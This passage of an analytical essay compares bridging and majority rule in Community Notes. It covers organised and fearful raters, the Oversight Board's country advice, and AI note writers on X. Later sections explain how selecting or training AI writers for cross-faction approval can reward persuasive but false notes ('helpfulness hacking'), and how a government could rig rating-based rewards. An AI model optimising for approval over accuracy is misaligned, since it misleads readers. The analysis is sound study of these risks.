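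Truong and colleagues did not test majority rule, but a hypothetical case shows how it compares with bridging. Suppose an organised group makes up a fifth of the 60–40 pool and half of its smaller faction. If the whole group votes against a true note that 75% of the other raters like, the note still gets 60% of the vote and appears under majority rule. Under bridging, which requires approval from half of each faction, the note fails unless every remaining member of the smaller faction approves. To publish a falsehood under majority rule, the group needs support from only 37.5% of the other raters. Under bridging, it needs half of the larger faction, whose members have no reason to help.

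Bridging makes it harder to push a false note through, but also makes it easier to block a true one. The protection against false notes also depends on identifying which side each rater is on. X infers this from past ratings, so people can pretend to be on a side they aren't. Laprevotte cites research in which accounts manipulated the algorithm by faking agreement between opponents.

A better model of the raters can help. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, add one number to X's formula for each rater:

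rating = μ + i_u + ρ_u × i_n + f_u × f_n

The new number, ρ_u, measures how closely a person's ratings follow the quality of notes after the model adjusts for leniency and viewpoint. Suppose two notes have quality scores of +0.4 and −0.4. If Ann's adjusted ratings are also +0.4 and −0.4, her ρ is 1. If Ben's are +0.1 and −0.1, his is 0.25, and he has less influence on the notes' scores. A partisan whose ratings depend only on her viewpoint gets a ρ near zero, however predictable she is. This avoids the main problem with weighting raters by consistency, which would give her a lot of influence.

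Goyal and colleagues tested the model on 45 million real ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election and added simulated attacks on well-rated notes. The attacks caused an average squared shift in those notes' scores that was 8% to 39% smaller than under a version of X's basic model. Organised suppression would therefore be harder but still possible. The model also reached the same precision with 26% to 40% fewer ratings, which could help true notes appear sooner.

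But the model estimates quality from the same ratings. If most people on both sides like a false note and dislike its correction, the model will score the false note at, say, +0.4 and the correction at −0.4. Someone who knows better and rates them the other way round would have a ρ of −1. The model doesn't allow negative values, so it would set that person's influence to zero if it weren't for a penalty that pulls everyone towards 1. The model therefore defends well against an organised minority but poorly against propaganda that most people believe.

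### Raters who are afraid

A government can distort ratings without organising anybody if people are afraid to disagree with it. Suppose an army has shelled a hospital and the government denies it in a post. One contributor proposes a true note under the post, linking to satellite images of the damage. Another proposes a false note under a genuine photograph of the ruins, claiming that the photograph is from an earlier war. Government supporters make up 60% of the raters and critics 40%. The table shows what happens if everyone rates honestly, if half of those who disagree with the government about a note don't rate it, and if half of them pretend to agree.

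| Behaviour | Note | Supporters approve | Critics approve | All raters | Majority rule | Bridging rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | True | 55% | 90% | 69% | Publishes | Publishes |
| Honesty | False | 60% | 20% | 44% | Blocks | Blocks |
| Silence | True | 38% | 82% | 53% | Publishes | Blocks |
| Silence | False | 75% | 33% | 61% | Publishes | Blocks |
| Pretence | True | 28% | 45% | 35% | Blocks | Blocks |
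| Pretence | False | 80% | 60% | 72% | Publishes | Publishes |

When raters are honest, bridging and majority rule both publish the true note and block the government's false one. If frightened people stay silent, bridging still blocks the false note, because most of the critics who do rate it oppose it, but it blocks the true note too. If frightened people pretend to agree with the government, both rules publish the false note and block the true one. Agreement across factions is then evidence against a note, but an outsider who saw only the ratings could not tell that this was happening.

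Meta hides the names of people who write and rate notes, which should reduce fear. In its March 2026 opinion on Meta's plans to expand Community Notes beyond the United States, the Oversight Board warned that authorities might still identify contributors from patterns in their behaviour. It also said that, if anonymity holds, notes could give people in a repressive country a rare chance to challenge the official story. That is plausible, since the table shows that honest ratings would expose the lie about the hospital under either rule.

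In wartime, the same result can occur even when nobody is afraid. If both parties trust the army, most of their members may sincerely accept that the photograph is old, just as both American parties accepted that Iraq had banned weapons. Requiring approval from people in the enemy country would stop the false note, but it would also let the enemy government's supporters veto any true report of their own side's attacks.

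Speed also matters. According to Bertani and colleagues, notes on X appear on average 26 hours after the post, while a post gets about half of its reposts within 6 hours. The Board cites research on five accounts that spread false information during the 2024 Southport riots in Britain. Only one of the 1,060 posts they shared at the height of the riots received a note. Notes could probably be published sooner under majority rule because they wouldn't need agreement from raters on both sides. But in a crisis, a rumour that most people wanted to believe would also be published sooner.

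### Prejudice that the main factions share

Suppose two rival parties each have the support of 45% of raters, and the remaining 10% belong to an ethnic minority. A false note blames the minority for a crime, and 70% of each party approve it, but nobody in the minority does. The note gets 63% approval overall, so it passes majority rule. It also passes a bridging rule that requires approval from at least half of each party, because the parties agree about the note even though they are opposed on other issues.

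The Board warns that shared prejudice towards a minority can serve as the "bridge" between dominant groups that disagree about other matters. A consortium of South Asian organisations gave it some evidence that this has happened on X in India, where political divisions run across religion, caste, language and ethnicity. The Board considered the evidence too limited to generalise from but the risk plausible enough to investigate.

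A model that learns a single axis from the ratings will tend to miss a small group, because the axis that best explains the data is usually the one that divides the most active raters. That axis need not be political. An expert told the Board that if raters in some country mainly divided over a football star, the algorithm would learn that division and reward agreement across it. If poverty or poor internet access keeps members of a minority out of the pool of raters, their disagreement will hardly show up.

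Meta could include several axes, and the Board's experts saw no technical obstacle. It could also name the groups in advance and require approval from each, as Remesh does. With the minority as a third group, the false note about the crime would score zero. However, just over half of that group, or about 5% of the pool, could then block any note, including a true one about its own leaders. Someone would also have to decide which groups count, and a government that could influence the decision could leave out the group it wanted to blame.

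### Where the Oversight Board would not use it

The Board's advice follows from what it takes Community Notes to assume, namely that a "diverse and independent set of contributors will evaluate content in good faith". These assumptions are close to the conditions that make agreement evidence of truth. The Board lists the kinds of country where it doubts that the assumptions hold:

| Condition in the country | The Board's advice | Main problem with agreement there |
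|---|---|---|
| Repressive government and weak civil society | Leave out until Meta shows that it can protect contributors | People hide their views |
| History of large disinformation networks | Leave out at first, until tests show that the safeguards work | One organisation can imitate many independent raters |
| Crisis or long conflict | Do not introduce | Armed groups can manipulate ratings, and notes come too late |
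| Lasting obstacles to internet access | Leave out | Some groups are missing from the pool |
| Languages that Meta can't yet support | Delay | Some groups can't take part, or understand "helpful" differently |
| Violent divisions that don't fit one axis | Use extreme caution and test first in more familiar settings | Raters may agree across the wrong division |

It adds that Meta should not introduce notes before or during a major election if its safeguards can't prevent misleading notes about the vote. It also gives more weight to cases where notes could cause harm than to cases where they would only fail to help. This is sensible because a false note that appears to have everyone's support may be more convincing than the same claim in an ordinary post.

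The opinion is a risk assessment, and most of its evidence comes from X. Meta gave the Board only limited figures, and the Board did not judge how well the American programme works. Meta said it had detected no organised manipulation, but the Board replied, in effect, that this proves little until outsiders can examine the data.

In September 2026, Meta started testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta expands Community Notes to Latin America*, names Mexico, Argentina, El Salvador and Venezuela among them. Venezuela has for years been in the lowest category of Freedom House's rankings, which Meta's Oversight Board recommends as one measure for identifying repressive countries. The Board urged Meta to keep professional fact-checking alongside the notes, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community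 Notes* (2026). Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, criticises the figures that Meta published with the announcement, which included more than 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 notes in the United States. These figures don't show whether the notes are accurate or whether the bridging rule would withstand a government's propaganda.

### When each rule is the better filter

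Whether bridging filters propaganda better than majority rule depends on the kinds of notes that contributors propose. If two countries each had 100 proposed notes that would all pass majority rule, bridging would publish only those that both factions accept.

| | Open but divided country | Country at war |
|---|---|---|
| Truths that both sides accept | 40 | 10 |
| Falsehoods that both sides accept | 5 | 30 |
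| Truths that only one side accepts | 30 | 40 |
| Falsehoods that only one side accepts | 25 | 20 |
| Precision under majority rule | 70% | 50% |
| Precision under bridging | 89% | 25% |

Bridging raises precision in the first country because the notes that both sides accept are true more often than the notes that only one side accepts (89% against 55%). It lowers precision in the second country, where the one-sided notes are true more often (67% against 25%). This comparison determines which rule is more precise whenever majority rule would publish all the notes of both kinds. Even in the first country, where bridging is more precise, it leaves out 30 of the 70 true notes.

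In a country with a free press, bridging is therefore probably better than majority rule at keeping party propaganda out of the notes. Parties there mostly spread falsehoods that their opponents have strong reason to expose, and the audits suggest that notes with cross-faction agreement are usually accurate. The advantage is greatest when one faction dominates the pool of raters. It is weaker when the aim is to correct as much propaganda as possible, because a determined faction can block corrections to its own side's posts.

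Majority rule does better in the second country, but half of the notes it publishes are false. Neither rule is a useful filter where people are afraid to disagree, or where a whole public sincerely believes its government. A platform could still publish a correction based on satellite images or foreign reporting, but it would have to overrule its own raters.

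## What happens when writers and AI models aim for agreement

In the examples so far, the wording of each note was fixed. But contributors know the rule, and X rewards those whose notes win approval from both sides. An author who wants that reward can keep rewording a note until it would pass, and an AI system can do this in seconds. Approval from both sides is then weaker evidence that a note is true, because it partly reflects how many wordings the author tried.

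Take the notes that flatter the left, where both factions endorse 45% of the true ones and 7% of the false ones. Suppose an author can predict the ratings, tries several wordings in private, and submits one that will pass. If every wording has a fresh chance at those rates, the evidence weakens quickly:

| Wordings tried | A version passes, if the claim is true | A version passes, if it is false | Likelihood ratio |
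|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 7% | 6.4 |
| 3 | 83% | 20% | 4.3 |
| 10 | 99.7% | 52% | 1.9 |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 97% | 1.03 |

Readers see only the winning version, so they can't tell the first row from the last. The table exaggerates the problem, though, because a rater who opens the link and finds the claim is false will reject every version of it. The ratio falls this fast only if raters respond mainly to wording.

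### Picking the best of many drafts

An honest author may have no fixed claim in mind and may simply choose the draft with the highest predicted approval. Suppose that

predicted approval = accuracy + palatability

and that the two vary independently from draft to draft, each following a bell curve. Palatability has a standard deviation of 2 and accuracy has one of 1. On average, the winning draft beats a typical draft by these amounts:

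| Number of drafts | Accuracy | Palatability | Predicted approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 2.75 | 3.44 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 4.49 | 5.61 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 5.80 | 7.25 |

Choosing from more drafts makes the winning draft more accurate, but four fifths of the gain in approval always comes from palatability, because palatability accounts for four fifths of the variance in approval. So the more drafts there are, the more the approval score overstates the improvement in accuracy.

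Accuracy also has a limit in practice. Once a few drafts give the right place and year for the photograph of the square, further drafts can improve only the tone.

Selecting the draft that both sides like best can even make a false result more likely, if some false drafts are more appealing than any accurate one. Suppose one draft in ten is false. Most false drafts score below every accurate draft, but one draft in 500 is false and appeals to both sides more than any accurate draft. A single draft is false 10% of the time. The highest-scoring of three drafts is false only 0.7% of the time and the highest-scoring of ten 2%, but the figure rises to 18% with 100 drafts and 86% with 1,000. Choosing among a few drafts removes most ordinary mistakes, but a larger pool is more likely to contain one of the rare false drafts that both sides prefer. This reversal wouldn't happen if accurate drafts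 could always match the appeal of false ones.

### AI writers on Community Notes

X admitted its first AI writer through a public interface in September 2025. These programs draft notes on posts that users have flagged, and human contributors rate the drafts like any others. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the incentives. They run the programme at SpaceXAI, and they explain that an AI writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate:

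hit rate = (helpful − not helpful) / (helpful + not helpful + undecided)

A writer with a hit rate of 10% can submit up to 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit up to 500. An undecided note counts against its writer once it has ten ratings. An AI writer that had proposed the accurate corrections in Los Angeles would probably have had its daily limit reduced as a result.

*AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a study by the free-market think tank R Street, covers the first seven months of AI note writing, to March 2026. In that time, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, 7.4% of the total.

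| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Published, political notes only | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| Rated not helpful | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Helpful, among notes that got a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |

The last row, which R Street treats as a measure of quality, leaves out every note that never got a verdict, including those that X blocked because their support came from one side, so we can learn little from it about contested claims. The comparison between AI and human writers also isn't quite fair. AI writers have the advantage of choosing among posts that users have already flagged, but in this period they often arrived after the human writers and collected fewer ratings.

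*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) dealt with these problems better. Li and Bakker built their own AI writer, ran it for three months, and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all preferred the AI notes on average, though right-leaning raters did so by the smallest margin. Among only those raters who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes still had a higher average score (0.21 against 0.18).

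The reasons raters ticked suggest that the AI notes' clearest advantages over human notes were in sourcing and tone. Among favourable ratings, 58% credited the AI notes with good sources, compared with 51% for human notes. This advantage was real to some extent, since an independent service rated the outlets cited in the AI notes as more factual (3.48 against 3.21 out of 5). Among critical ratings, 15% called the AI notes argumentative or biased, compared with 22% for human notes. The share of critical ratings that called the notes incorrect was 24.0% for AI notes and 22.6% for human notes, a difference small enough to be chance. Raters may still have called AI notes incorrect less often overall, because those notes drew fewer critical ratings.

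In R Street's data, the most common complaint about AI notes was that they were unnecessary, as when a note corrected a joke. This complaint accounted for half of the notes' "not helpful" ratings.

AI systems have since taken over much of the writing. According to the news site Indicator, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. In June, SpaceXAI's Community Writer alone produced 52% of published notes.

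None of these studies graded published AI notes for accuracy. The nearest check is of human-written notes about health. *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared 634 notes that raters had found helpful with 634 that they had rejected. A language model judged whether each note's sources were relevant and whether the note represented them faithfully. Of the approved notes, 75% passed both tests, against 44% of the rejected ones. Approval is therefore some evidence of good sourcing, which the vaccine audit could not show. However, the rejected notes had received a clear "not helpful" verdict, so the comparison doesn't cover notes that divided the factions.

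A quarter of the approved notes still failed. One, on a post about heart disease and COVID-19 vaccines, cited a page that didn't mention the vaccines. Such a note can be true, which may be why the pass rate is so far below the 97.5% in the vaccine audit. Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy, but they didn't measure fluency. A simpler explanation is that many raters never opened the links. When OpenAI's o3 model wrote notes for the same posts, its notes passed both tests 94% of the time on the posts with approved notes and 90% on the others. A language model graded the notes, though, and it may have been lenient with another model's writing.

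Human raters do catch some AI errors. *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) describes raters voting down a bot's notes that wrongly treated Donald Trump as having left office for good in 2021. Another AI note claimed that genuine footage of an October 2025 protest in Boston dated from 2017. X never published the note, but screenshots of the draft spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted. In *World's First AI Community Note*, the developer nathanpmyoung admits that his program "loves to say that something didn't happen" after seeing only a little research.

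### Training a model on ratings from both sides

An AI writer can also learn from the ratings. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed a method that they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. (*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for training on citations, which is a different signal.) The method has three steps:

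1. Train one model to predict how various kinds of users would rate a note.
2. Combine the predicted ratings into an expected note intercept.
3. Train the writing model to produce notes with a high expected intercept.

Several people who work on Community Notes helped write the paper, which openly discusses the dangers. If the notes that raters find helpful are not always accurate, training could produce persuasive but false notes, which the paper calls "helpfulness hacking". Better models could also assemble solid-looking evidence for almost any claim. The paper warns that notes might converge on one "optimally inoffensive" style, that human writers might lose interest, and that raters might not keep up with the volume.

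Li and colleagues suggest preventing blandness by rewarding unusual notes as well as popular ones. That could make notes more varied, but wouldn't make them more accurate. In the example with the crowd-pleasers, a model that explored more widely would find them sooner.

SpaceXAI has since said that its Community Writer uses two models, Grok 4.20 and CN Grok, and that it gave CN Grok extra training on Community Notes data so that the model would write notes people find helpful. X counts a note as helpful only when both sides approve, so this amounts to training on cross-faction agreement. Miller and colleagues don't specify whether the training predicts each faction's ratings separately, as the original proposal would. X also expects to learn from its newer "collaborative notes", which an AI drafts and contributors help revise. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to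 write the first draft* (2026) quotes Keith Coleman, who heads the programme, describing them as "continuous learning from community feedback".

The Community Writer selects for agreement at several other points. It takes up to three drafts from each model and keeps the one that a scoring model trained on past ratings scores highest. If a note hasn't passed after one hour, the system may submit a new version, and it may do so again after three hours. It also deletes notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. Choosing the best of three drafts is mild selection and may well do more good than harm. Training selects more strongly, because the model's outputs come to reflect very many past verdicts.

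The system chooses its subjects in the same way. Over four weeks in June 2026, it drafted notes on 76,787 posts in its largest feed, submitted notes on 8,981 of them, and got notes published on 946. One of its models searches for posts where a note is likely to succeed. This saves raters' time, but it would also steer the system away from elections and towards scams, much as the simple bridging that Milli and colleagues studied pushed controversial links down the feed.

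Miller and colleagues measure success by publication, speed and how few ratings the notes use up. Their design would allow a better test that also measures accuracy. On a random tenth of posts, the system could submit a note from each model if both notes had passed its filters. Fact-checkers could then grade the accuracy of each pair without knowing which model wrote which note. If CN Grok's notes won more approval but were no more accurate, the training would have taught it mainly to write notes that raters find acceptable.

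### Whether such a signal is hard to capture

Supporters of this kind of training can argue that it makes a model harder for a government or company to bias. When the reward depends on ratings from opposed groups, the government or company has to influence both groups instead of just one.

The argument is weaker for training than for publishing notes. Suppose a model must answer a question about the shelled hospital, and its reward is the lower of two ratings, one from government supporters and one from critics. At first both groups rate the accurate answer 70 out of 100. Supporters rate the government's version 80 and critics rate it 20, while both rate the answer "accounts differ" 40, so the accurate answer earns the highest reward. Then the government orders its supporters to rate the accurate answer 10 and the government's version 100.

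| Answer | Supporters | Critics | Average | Lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The army shelled the hospital | 10 | 70 | 40 | 10 |
| The photograph is from an earlier war | 100 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Accounts differ | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

A reward based on the average now favours the government's version. The bridging reward favours the evasive answer, which is better than a lie but still suits a government with something to hide. If the government also ordered supporters to rate the evasive answer 10, the government's version would win with a score of 20. X can leave a post without a note when the factions disagree, but training that ranks answers will reinforce whichever scores highest. A developer could reduce this risk by giving no reward to answers below a minimum score.

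A company has more control than this example suggests, because it usually decides who may rate, which divisions count and how to turn ratings into a reward. X publishes its ratings and scoring code, so outsiders can check for manipulation in a way they can't when a company hires its raters privately. But outsiders can't tell from published ratings what a model has learned from them.

AI writing is also concentrated among a few operators, whose identities and models are mostly unknown, and R Street warns that they could introduce a consistent bias. Raters from opposing sides would probably block a partisan bias, but they would be much less likely to notice one on a subject that doesn't divide them, such as a preference for one company's products.

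People who give honest judgments can still share mistakes, and pooling their judgments passes those mistakes on. Republicans and Democrats both overestimate foreign aid spending, so a model trained on what both find plausible would learn that overestimate, and a chatbot could then repeat it to people outside the pool.

### Checks from outside the ratings

Since ratings alone can't identify a neutral centre, let alone the truth, a developer needs some information that doesn't come from raters. The Community Writer already gets some from one of its filters, which compares screenshots of a post with screenshots of the pages the note cites. If a note says a picture is out of context, the cited page must contain exactly the same picture. The note about the packed square would pass only if its link led to that photograph in its original setting. This test is far stricter than X's general requirement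 that 95% of an AI writer's links work. However, a page with the right picture can still give the wrong date.

Wu and colleagues propose checking a note's relevance first, then its faithfulness to the sources, and its helpfulness only if it passes both. When a reward adds accuracy and appeal together, a very appealing note can make up for being wrong, but it can't do so if it has to pass an accuracy check first. If a check caught nine in ten of the false but very appealing drafts and let every accurate draft through, the highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts would be false 18% of the time instead of 86%. That error rate is still high, and training a model to pass the check would make the remaining errors harder to catch.

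Experts can also grade some notes directly. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) develops a method of this kind for cases where an easily obtained score stands in for the real goal. The method uses a smaller set of items with reference labels to correct the score before training. One experiment, on clinical notes written from transcripts of medical encounters, counts invented measurements separately from overall quality. Its reference labels come from a stronger AI model, so they don't guarantee that the notes are clinically accurate.

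Experts should concentrate on the notes that the system selects, especially those with the highest predicted approval, because a random sample could miss the problem. In the earlier example, there is a 55% chance that 300 random drafts would include no crowd-pleasers, which would make the system look safe. But if the experts graded 300 drafts that had each won against 999 others, about 260 would be false. Professional fact-checkers could do this work. The 29 interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* thought AI writers and community notes could complement their work but not replace it.

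Contributors can supply evidence too, if the platform asks for more than a rating. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,146 versions of collaborative notes. The AI was most likely to adopt suggestions that corrected facts or added context. Notes' scores from raters rose most after suggestions that challenged the main claim, though the analysis rests on only 285 revisions. X also published collaborative notes less often than those written by people or AI alone, largely because few people took part. Still, a contributor who writes "this photograph is from 2019, here is the original" gives the model something to check, which a "not helpful" rating doesn't.

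Some claims become easier to judge with time, as officials publish final counts and reporters trace photographs, but an AI writer's hit rate covers only the last two weeks. A platform could grade a sample of notes again after six months and cut the quota of writers whose published notes turned out to be false. It could also restore quota to writers whose rejected notes turned out to be right, so that an AI writer would not end up with a smaller quota for correcting a claim that one faction wanted to believe.
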